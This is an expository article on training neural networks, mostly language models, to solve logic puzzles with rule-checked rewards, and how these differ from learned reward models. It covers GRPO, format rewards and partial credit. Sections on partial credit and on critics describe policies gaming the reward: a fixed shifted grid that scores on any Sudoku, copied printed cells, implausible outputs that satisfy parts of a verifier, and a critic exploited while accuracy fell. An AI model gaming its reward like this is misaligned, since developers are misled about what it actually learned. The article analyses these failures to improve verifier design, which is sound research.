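# Rule-checked rewards for training neural networks to solve logic puzzles, and how they differ from learned reward models

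## Logic puzzles, neural solvers and the ways to score an answer

A rule-checked reward is a score that a program gives to a neural network's answer during training, based on whether the answer obeys rules the program can test. In the simplest version, an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes passing answers more likely. Logic puzzles suit this method unusually well because their rules are exact and a generator can produce as many new puzzles as needed. Nobody knows how to write a checking program for much of what people ask of a language model, such as a helpful explanation or a decent poem, so developers train a second neural network, called a learned reward model, to predict how good an answer is. Both kinds of score can be wrong, and a network trained on a faulty score can learn its errors as well as the intended skill.

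### Puzzles as constraints

Computer scientists treat a Sudoku as a constraint-satisfaction problem. Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2006), in *Constraint Programming*, define such a problem by its variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints, each of which specifies the combinations of values that some of the variables may take together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and breaks no constraint. A problem may have no solution, exactly one, or thousands.

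In a standard Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells, and each cell's domain is the digits 1 to 9. Every row, column and 3×3 box has what Rossi and colleagues call an all-different constraint, which means that no two cells in the group may hold the same digit. There are 27 of these constraints, plus one for each printed digit, which fixes the value of its cell. Without the printed-digit constraints, any correctly filled grid would solve every standard Sudoku.

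Knights-and-knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each inhabitant makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, released a generated dataset of these puzzles that later training experiments have reused, and they write the whole puzzle as one formula. Let $B_i$ be true if person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be the statement that person $i$ made. A solution must make this true:

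$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \left(B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i\right)$$

The large wedge stands for "and", repeated over all $N$ people. The formula means that each person is a knight exactly when that person's statement is true. So there is one true-or-false variable and one constraint per person.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study that trained a language model on puzzles from this dataset, gives a small example. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. With two people and two roles, there are four possible assignments, few enough to test by hand. An "if and only if" statement is true when both halves are true or both are false.

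| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false, from a knight | false, from a knight | breaks both constraints |
| knight | knave | true, from a knight | true, from a knave | breaks Oliver's constraint |
| knave | knight | false, from a knave | true, from a knight | breaks neither |
| knave | knave | true, from a knave | false, from a knave | breaks Zoey's constraint |

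The only consistent assignment is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A shorter way to reach it starts with Oliver's statement. If Oliver is a knight, the statement is true and Zoey must be a knave. If Oliver is a knave, the statement is false, which also makes Zoey a knave. Zoey is therefore lying, so Oliver must be a knight.

The puzzles have a single answer because they are selected for it. From 100,000 random generations, Xie and colleagues estimated that only about 30% of eight-person puzzles have a unique solution. The rest have several or none. *Logic-RL* describes each of its puzzles as having one unambiguous answer, which makes scoring much simpler.

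### Symbolic and neural solvers

A symbolic solver is a program that takes a puzzle's variables, domains and constraints and looks for a solution by exact search. On a Sudoku, it might begin by crossing out the digits that the printed ones rule out for each empty cell. Then it picks a cell with few digits left, tries one, and crosses out again. If any cell is left with no possible digit, the guess was wrong, so the program backs up and tries the next digit. Rossi and colleagues call such a search complete because it will find a solution if one exists and can otherwise show that there is none. General-purpose symbolic solvers include Z3 and SAT solvers. SAT solvers work on true-or-false variables, so they fit knights-and-knaves puzzles directly.

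Researchers who train neural networks on puzzles that such programs can already solve mostly don't need the solutions. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues chose logic puzzles because they could set the difficulty and check the answers easily, and they wanted to see whether the training would carry over to competition mathematics.

A neural solver lacks the guarantee of complete search. The most familiar kind is a language model, which reads the puzzle as text, writes out some reasoning, and puts its conclusion, such as "(1) Zoey is a knave (2) Oliver is a knight", in a marked place. A short program then has to find and parse that conclusion before it can be scored.

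The other sort, a grid network, takes a partly filled grid as input and outputs values for all the cells at once, without writing any text. An early example is *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019), a network layer whose adjustable numbers serve as logical clauses. Trained on solved Sudokus without being given the rules, it solved 98.3% of the test puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model of *Less is More* (2025) also maps a whole grid to a whole grid, using a small network that repeatedly revises its own draft.

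Repeated revision seems to matter a great deal. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several designs on 500 held-out puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard boards. Two networks that revise their output over up to 16 rounds solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles. A plain transformer and a GRU, an older design, each produced a grid in one pass and solved almost none. A later recursive network in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), with only about 105,000 adjustable numbers, solved 85.7% of its test boards from one view of each and 99.3% from 1,024 views. The two papers used different test sets, so their percentages don't show how much accuracy has improved.

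Grid networks are small but inflexible. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that two earlier designs trained on 9×9 grids cannot process a 16×16 Sudoku, because the larger grid contains symbols they cannot represent. A language model can attempt any puzzle that someone can write down. More important for this report, the two grid designs learn their answers from stored solutions and use reinforcement learning only to decide when to stop revising. Most findings on rule-checked rewards therefore concern language models.

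### Learning from solutions and learning from a score

In supervised training, the network is given a puzzle with its solution, and each update makes that solution a more probable output. Xie and colleagues trained models this way on knights and knaves puzzles, in one version with only the answers and in another with machine-written reasoning steps as well. Both versions need a person or program to supply the text that the model imitates. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this text, because the model produces its own answers, a verifier scores each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the network in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers that training changes.

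The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning language model. To train the first version, R1-Zero, the team sampled 16 outputs per question and scored them on the final answer and on a simple format. They did not prescribe how the model should reason, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold it back. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* likened the process to a person completing a puzzle by trial and error. A person stuck on a Sudoku has more information, though, because they can see which two 7s clash, while a score for the final answer is usually a single number that doesn't show where the mistake is.

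### Three scores and two kinds of error

A verifier is whatever decides if an answer earns the reward, and for a logic puzzle there are three main candidates.

A rule check is a program that accepts an answer if and only if it meets every rule the program encodes. For Zoey and Oliver, the program evaluates the two equivalences in the formula. For a Sudoku, it checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes and the printed digits. A rule check needs no stored solution and accepts any valid one.

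A reference match accepts an answer only if it equals one stored answer, which usually comes from a symbolic solver. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues give the full answer score only when every role matches the stored solution. *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) also uses a reference match to measure Sudoku accuracy, counting a grid as correct only if all 81 cells match the stored grid.

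A learned reward model is a neural network trained on labelled or ranked answers to predict how good a new answer is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive right answer to compare with, so a scorer has to weigh clarity and helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training one model with both approaches, using learned reward models for general requests such as creative writing and rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic.

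A correct rule check and a correct reference match accept the same answers when a puzzle has exactly one solution, which is probably why authors so often describe them as the same thing. If a puzzle has two solutions, the rule check accepts both, but the reference match accepts only the one stored as the reference.

Such a rejection is a false negative, in which the verifier withholds the reward from an answer that does the intended task. A false positive is a reward for an answer that does not do the intended task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines both against the reward that the designer intended. Small programming mistakes can cause either error in the island puzzle. If a programmer encodes Zoey's statement but forgets Oliver's, the wrong assignment "Zoey knight, Oliver knave" passes, as the second row of the table shows,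 and receives full reward. If the program looks for the word "knave" and the model writes that Zoey is a liar, the correct answer receives no reward.

Whether a reward counts as a false positive depends on what the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive too. For example, a model that picks roles at random gets Zoey and Oliver right one time in four. The program works as written when it rewards that lucky guess, whether the designer wanted valid reasoning or only a correct answer.

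### Where the name comes from

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of open language models, introduced the name. It kept the method of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model, which supplies the score, with a verification function. The training set held 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, scored by matching the extracted answer to a stored one. The other half were instructions with testable requirements, each with its own checking function.

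The term has deliberately covered both reference matches and rule checks from the beginning. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". However, some tasks have a checking function and many correct solutions, so there is no single ground truth to store. The name they chose is more accurate, but it makes it easy to overlook which of the two checks an experiment used.

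Lambert traces the practice, which is older than its name, to work from 2022 that used correct answers as a training signal for language-model reasoning, and credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to deploy this type of training successfully. R1 spread the practice because DeepSeek published the method and the model's weights in January 2025. Its reinforcement-learning data included 15,000 logic questions, among them zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have taken inspiration from R1 "one way or another". *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reuses the island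 puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, with the same two statements.

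## How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Training with a rule-checked reward repeats one step, which starts with a puzzle and ends with a small change to the network's weights. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes training runs that return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. A puzzle generator makes reusing questions unnecessary.

### From a puzzle to a score

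In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 programs that generate problems and check answers. Their Sudoku generator doesn't need to solve anything because it starts from a finished grid. It shuffles the grid with moves that keep it valid, such as swapping two rows that run through the same boxes or exchanging every 3 with every 7, then blanks out some cells at random. The resulting puzzle always has a solution but may have more than one, so the verifier checks answers against the Sudoku rules rather than the original grid.

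The policy then generates a group of answers to the same puzzle, commonly 8 or 16. The answers differ because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it computes.

Before a Sudoku check can run, a parser has to find the 81 digits in each answer's text. Lambert mentions several conventions that make this easy, such as putting the result in a box or between tags, so that a short search pattern can find it regardless of the reasoning before it. *GDSD* (2026), which trains language models on 4×4 Sudokus, describes parsing details that most papers omit. Its parser takes the digits inside the last answer tag. If there are fewer than 16, it pads them with zeros, and if there are more, it cuts off the extras. If there is no answer, the reward is 0.

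The way an answer is parsed affects the reward. If the model leaves out the first digit of an otherwise correct grid and the parser adds a zero at the end to fill the gap, every digit lands one cell too early and most cells no longer match the solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### From scores to advantages

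A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy already solves a puzzle nearly every time, one more success carries hardly any information, while a success on a puzzle that it usually fails is worth reinforcing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each answer with the others in its group. If the $G$ answers to one puzzle earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

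$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take eight answers, of which two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A correct answer gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

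| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no such answer | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no such answer |

If only one of the eight answers is correct, it gets a large positive advantage, while a single wrong answer among seven correct ones gets a negative advantage of the same size. When all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero.

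Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that dividing gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward, because a small standard deviation makes the advantages larger. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division, so the two correct answers in the example would get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25.

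The group mean is also a rough estimate of the policy's true success rate. If the policy solves a puzzle once in a hundred tries and one answer in a group of eight happens to be right, the group mean is 0.125 instead of 0.01, so the success looks less exceptional than it was. Gupta and Joshi report a systematic bias that makes advantages too small on hard questions and too large on easy ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video generator to draw solutions to mazes and other puzzles. They found that groups of four or fewer gave noisy advantages and going beyond 16 brought diminishing returns.

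### From advantages to weights

The update rests on a piece of calculus that is older than language models. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to some puzzle, and $r(y)$ for the reward. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers, and its gradient (the direction in which to move the weights so that it rises fastest) is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

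The last expression is an average over answers sampled from the policy, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The reward enters only as a number, so the program that computes it doesn't need to be differentiable and can contain any loops, look-ups and yes-or-no tests.

GRPO puts the advantage in place of the raw reward and splits each answer into its tokens. Without its extra terms, the direction of the update in *DeepSeekMath* is

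$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $x$ is the puzzle, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length. In the example, the update makes every token of the two correct answers more probable, with weight 1.73, and every token of the six wrong answers less probable, with weight 0.58. All the tokens in one answer share the same weight. A false step in an answer that ended well gets the same push as the good steps around it, a problem that step-level rewards try to address. GRPO also has no means of telling a deserved reward from a false positive. As Gupta and Joshi put it, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

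Most implementations limit how far training can move the network in two ways. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from moving a token's probability far from its old value, and a KL penalty pulls the network back towards a copy of itself from before the training. Their importance seems to depend on the setting. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained small models on Sudoku, knights and knaves and two arithmetic puzzles, and found that their own model needed neither clipping nor the penalty. When Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty early in training, their model could start producing implausible images that satisfied parts of the verifier.

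In *Neuro-Symbolic Sudoku Solver*, Hathidara and Pandey (2023) applied REINFORCE, the simplest form of this update, to Sudoku before the term RLVR existed. They trained a network that fills one cell per move, with a reward of 1 for completing the grid and a penalty of 0.01 for every move. They chose REINFORCE because the network samples its moves, and sampling has no usable derivative. Their grids had at most ten empty cells. With eight empty cells, the network solved 68% of the grids when it had 80 moves and all of them when it had 729, which suggests a good deal of trial and error.

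A checked answer can also become a training example for imitation. Han and colleagues had an already trained policy attempt 50,000 unlabelled knights-and-knaves puzzles, kept the answers that the verifier accepted, and fine-tuned the policy on them with an ordinary supervised loss. After five rounds, accuracy had risen from 79.8% to 99.1%. The method works only if the policy already gets some puzzles right.

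### Paying for the format

At the start of training, a model may reason sensibly about a Sudoku but never put its grid where the parser can read it. If the verifier gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers, a readable wrong answer earns no more than a missing one. A model that never writes a readable answer therefore always gets 0, and the reward can't train it to start writing them.

Zeng and colleagues use a third reward value to distinguish unreadable answers from wrong ones. Their Sudoku verifier gives −1 if it cannot parse the output into a grid of the right size, 0 if the grid breaks a rule and +1 if the grid is valid. Suppose none of eight answers solves the puzzle, but five of them parse. The mean reward is −0.375, so each of the five wrong grids gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each unreadable answer gets about −1.29. The update therefore makes the wrong grids more likely, because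 they are in the right format. Once all eight answers parse, their format scores are equal and cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so only differences in correctness can change the weights.

Other designs split the format reward into small parts. For a set of school arithmetic problems, *Back on Track* (2026) gives 0.125 for each correctly placed tag, 0.5 for the general pattern, 0.5 for exact line breaks, 0.5 if the answer is a whole number and 2.0 if it is correct. With two pairs of tags, a wrong whole number in perfect format scores 2.0, half the score of a correct answer in the same format. *Logic-RL* also scores the format separately from the answer, and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reuses its reward.

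Rewarding correct formatting has a drawback. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses rewards that are highest for a correct answer, lower for a wrong answer in the right format and lowest for an unformatted one. On problems that the model can rarely solve but can easily format, such a reward pushes it towards whatever reasoning makes good formatting likely. The alternative is to teach the format by imitation first. Han and colleagues fine-tuned every model on solved examples before any reinforcement learning. This raised their main model's Sudoku score from 0% to 64%, so it taught the model far more than the format.

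### Groups that teach nothing

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy has spent computing time on them and the puzzle contributes nothing to the update. If the policy solves a puzzle with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers under a binary reward ends this way with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When training compares rewards within a group of answers to the same puzzle, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. If each of eight answers is independently correct with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, about 43% at $p = 0.1$ and about 92% at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. A run can therefore stall because the puzzles are too hard or because the model has mastered them.

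GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that Han and colleagues used for comparison, solved 0.8% of their Sudokus after fine-tuning on solved examples, and still solved 0.8% after GRPO-style training. At that rate, about 94% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct grid. On knights and knaves, the model started at 92.7% and gained 0.1 percentage points. On the two arithmetic puzzles, it started at 45% and 28% and gained 16 and 19 points. These gains are consistent with the formula, but four puzzles are too few to establish a pattern, and the tasks differ in other ways.

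The best-known remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), which samples answers to more prompts than it needs, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this filter, more groups would become entirely correct as the policy improved, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch and making the gradient noisier. *DAPO* reports that training with the filter reaches the same performance in fewer steps. Puzzles that the policy never solves still provide no training signal, because their groups are always discarded.

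*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection. When every prompt gets the same number of samples, hard prompts mostly drop out, and training narrows to prompts of medium difficulty. The paper proposes drawing more samples for harder prompts, but the number needed rises steeply as the success rate falls. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 69 answers to have an even chance of at least one success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps *DAPO*'s filter and increases the advantage of rare correct answers.

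Some evidence weighs against filtering at all. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked around step 75, and that the run with the filter then did worse than the run without it, even though it used more sampling. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. That explanation is hard to reconcile with *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps a whole group if it contains both correct and incorrect answers and otherwise discards it, but the measured decline in performance may still be real.

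Puzzle generators allow a more direct remedy, since they can produce puzzles that the policy solves some of the time. Hathidara and Pandey began with three empty cells and added more as training went on. Zeng and colleagues automatically raise a problem type's difficulty whenever the model reaches 90% accuracy on the hardest current level of that type. They also track the effective prompt ratio, which is the share of prompts whose answers don't all earn the same reward. This ratio is useful to monitor during training because when it falls, more of the generated text contributes nothing to the update.

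### Full marks only, or partial credit

Changing the reward is another way to get a signal from hard puzzles. A binary reward gives 0 to both a grid of random digits and a grid with one mistake.

Take a correctly solved Sudoku and swap two digits that stand in the same row of the same box, in cells that the puzzle left empty. If they are a 5 and a 3, the row still contains each digit once, and so does the box. One column now has two 3s and no 5, and another has two 5s and no 3. The other 25 of the 27 groups still pass. The grid is wrong, and how wrong it looks depends on the reward:

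| Reward | Score of the swapped grid |
|---|---|
| Binary rule check | 0 |
| Share of the 27 rows, columns and boxes that pass | 25/27, about 0.93 |
| Share of all 81 cells that match the stored solution | 79/81, about 0.98 |
| Share of the empty cells filled correctly (if 51 were empty) | 49/51, about 0.96 |

Published training runs on Sudoku often base the reward on the number of correct cells. *DiffThinker* (2025) uses the share of all 81 cells that are correct, explaining that the models solved so few puzzles that exact matching left almost no signal. *GDSD* counts only the cells that were empty at the start. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) does the same for Sudoku, so five correct cells out of eight blanks score 0.625, and it also rewards zebra puzzles by the share of the answer that matches. All three papers compare answers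 with a stored solution, so their rewards are graded forms of the reference match. Only the share of passing groups can be computed from the rules alone.

The argument for partial credit is that it lets the policy learn before its first full success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests a strong form of this idea, that dense rewards could teach a language model behaviour it almost never produces on its own.

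Zhu and colleagues directly compared binary rewards with partial credit on puzzles, although the model they used generates video. They trained it with group-relative advantages in groups of 16 and tested it on 1,000 new puzzles of each type. On mazes, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% with a binary reward and to 72.2% with partial credit. In FlowFree, coloured paths must join pairs of endpoints without crossing and fill the board. The model's success rate on these puzzles went from 2.4% to 2.5% after 1,000 steps with a binary reward, and to 7.9% with partial credit.

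With 1,000 test puzzles, the difference on mazes could easily be due to chance, but the difference on FlowFree is much too large for that. Zhu and colleagues attribute the FlowFree result to the lack of successes to learn from. This probably explains most of the difference, but if every board had the same 2.4% chance of being solved, about a third of the groups of 16 would still have contained a success, so the successes were presumably concentrated on a few easy boards. Partial credit helped training make progress, but a score of 7.9% is still far from solving the task.

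A model can also earn partial credit without working on the puzzle it was given. Suppose it writes the digits 1 to 9 in the top row of a Sudoku and shifts them by one more place in each row below. Every row and column passes and every box fails, so this grid would earn two thirds (18/27) of the marks for rows, columns and boxes on any Sudoku, regardless of its printed digits. *DiffThinker*'s formula counts the printed cells as well as the ones the model has to fill in. On a puzzle with 30 printed cells, a model that copies them and fills the rest with nonsense scores at least 0.37. Zhu and colleagues' FlowFree reward gives 35% of the marks for keeping the given endpoints in place, so a video of an untouched board would presumably earn those marks.

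GRPO can turn small differences in such scores into large advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. If seven grids pass 24 groups and one passes 25, the better grid gets an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a lone correct solution gets under a binary reward. A policy can therefore receive the largest possible advantage for fixing one column in a grid that is still far from solved.

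Zeng and colleagues limit the reward for partial solutions. In one of their problems, the model must find a path through a network of $N$ points that visits each point exactly once. If $x$ of the path's $N-1$ links exist in the network, the reward is $(x/(N-1))^5$. For a path with ten links, the reward is 0.03 if five exist and 0.59 if nine do, so the model gets most of the reward only when it is close to a complete solution. For Sudoku, they give no credit for a nearly valid grid.

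Partial credit also calls for caution in programming, where its natural form is the share of tests a program passes. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that this reward leaves far fewer groups without a signal than an all-or-nothing reward does, but that the trained model can still end up worse. The number of informative groups is therefore not a reliable measure of a reward's quality. A general reason, given in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is that every component added to a reward is one more thing the policy can exploit. Partial credit seems worth the risk when full solutions are so rare that a binary reward provides no signal. When the policy already succeeds fairly often, the maze result gives no reason to add it.

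A rule check can supply much more detail than a share. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) contains 62,231 puzzles of 94 types and a checker that runs after every move and reports how many rules the board breaks, which ones, and in which cells. Waugh proposes basing rewards on these counts, for instance by giving one for each move that lowers the number of violations, but reports no training run that does so. One risk is that a reward for having few clashes would favour an untouched Sudoku, which has none, over a nearly finished grid with two.

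Waugh did test whether models can use the messages while they solve. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in a single attempt and 56.0% when it could make moves, check the board and correct itself. Some of that gain may come from the extra turns rather than the messages.

### Turning the rules into a loss

The methods described so far use only the number the verifier returns. A grid network outputs a probability for every digit in every cell, so researchers can also apply the rules directly to those probabilities. They write the rules as a loss, a quantity that training reduces, and differentiate it.

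In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2022) compute a training penalty from a puzzle's rules, which they write as clauses over true-or-false statements. For two neighbouring cells in a Sudoku row, one clause is "the first cell is not 9, or the second cell is not 9". Suppose the network gives 9 a probability of 0.8 in the first cell and 0.7 in the second. These round to $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, meaning that both cells hold a 9. The penalty for this clause is the product $v_1 v_2$, which is 1 when the clause is broken and 0 otherwise.

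The network can't learn from the penalty if the gradient is computed directly, because the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. If the first probability falls from 0.80 to 0.79, for example, it still rounds to 1 and the penalty doesn't change. Yang and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator. They round as usual when they compute the penalty, but replace the derivative of the rounding step with 1 when they compute the gradient. The derivative of $v_1 v_2$ with respect to each probability is then 1, so training lowers both.

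Only one of the two 9s has to change to satisfy this clause, and the clause doesn't determine which. If the puzzle prints a 9 in the first cell, however, Yang and colleagues fix $v_1$ at 1, so the whole correction applies to the second cell. They give a clause extra weight in the loss when the known facts leave only one way to satisfy it. Another term makes the network more confident about clauses it already satisfies.

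Two older approaches avoid the rounding. Semantic loss, which Yang and colleagues build on, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output satisfies all the rules. It is exact, but computing it requires compiling the rules into a special kind of circuit, which takes too much computation for most practical tasks. Fuzzy logic replaces "and" and "or" with smooth arithmetic on the probabilities. This takes little computation, but it can change the logic, including whether a set of rules has any solution.

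A constraint loss provides far more information about a single output than a reward does. It shows which cells clash and which way their probabilities should move, and it needs neither a group of samples nor a correct answer found by chance. But someone has to translate the rules into clauses, and the network has to output a probability for every variable. A language model that writes out its reasoning doesn't do that. It samples thousands of tokens, and a parser then extracts the finished grid from the text. Gradients can't pass through the sampling or the parser. A reward needs only the finished text, which is probably the main reason work on language models has settled on rewards.

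Han and colleagues combined a rule check with a learned critic. Their main model refines a set of continuous vectors over dozens of steps and turns them into words only at the end. They trained the critic, a second network, to predict from the partly refined vectors whether the rule-based verifier would accept the final answer, then sent gradients back through the critic to train the main model. On Game24, in which four numbers must combine to make 24, plain policy gradients raised accuracy from 44.0% to 47.4%, and their best critic raised it to 58.2%. On Sudoku, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.9% with policy gradients and to 68.7% with a critic.

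The critic had to keep learning as the policy changed. When Han and colleagues stopped updating it during the Game24 training, its predicted chance of success rose towards 100% while the answers got worse, and by the end 0.5% of them were correct.

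## What checking costs compared with solving, in theory and in practice

The verifier must score every answer the policy samples, which can be millions in one training run. Logic puzzles suit this kind of training because a program can check a solution quickly even when finding one is hard. Complexity theory makes the difference between checking and solving precise for puzzles that can grow without limit, but most training runs use small puzzles.

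### Checking a finished grid

To check a completed Sudoku, a program goes through each row, column and box and ticks off the digits. If a digit appears twice in one of these groups, the grid breaks a rule. The 27 groups of nine cells take 243 look-ups, and comparing the answer with, say, 30 digits given in the puzzle brings the total to 273 steps. On a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the same procedure takes $3N^2$ look-ups and at most $N^2$ comparisons, so a 25×25 grid needs no more than 2,500 steps.

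Complexity theorists put such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. Formally, a set $L$ of yes-instances is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a checking program $V$, which runs in time polynomial in the size of $x$, such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } c \text{ with } |c| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,c) = 1$$

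For Sudoku, $x$ is the printed grid, the question is whether it has a solution, and the certificate $c$ is a completed grid. The program $V$ is the rule check. The definition requires no certificate when the answer is "no".

Finding the certificate can be much harder than checking it. A puzzle with 51 empty cells can be filled in $9^{51}$, or about $4.6 \times 10^{48}$, ways. A symbolic solver looks at only a tiny share of these, because each digit it places rules out many others, but no known method is fast on every large grid.

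### How hard solving is in theory

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Yato and Seta proved in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* (2003) that generalised Sudoku, which has an $n^2 \times n^2$ grid with $n \times n$ boxes, is NP-complete.

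The University of Oxford's course page *NP-completeness of SUDOKU* explains the proof using Latin squares, which are $n \times n$ grids in which every row and column contains each of $n$ symbols once. Completing a partly filled Latin square is NP-complete. For example, to translate a 3×3 Latin square into a 9×9 Sudoku, one can place its three rows in the top rows of the three boxes down the left edge, then fill the other 72 cells so that these nine can hold only 1, 2 and 3. The Sudoku rules then put the same constraints on the nine cells as the Latin square rules do, so each solution of one puzzle corresponds to one solution of the other.

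NP-completeness makes Sudoku hard only if P, the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, differs from NP. Whether they differ was still an open problem in early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe they do, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes so too, but doesn't expect to live to see a proof by people or machines.

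Scott Aaronson, another theorist, is more hopeful. OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices, and he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin quote him as predicting in the same post that such a proof "is not far".

One common assumption about solving did fall in 2026. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, the task is to satisfy a list of clauses with three true-or-false statements each. The exponential time hypothesis held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. For formulas with $m$ clauses of any fixed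 length, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This still grows faster than any polynomial, so it leaves P versus NP open. It also makes no difference to anyone solving puzzles. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in a computer's memory. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an 18-page elementary proof.

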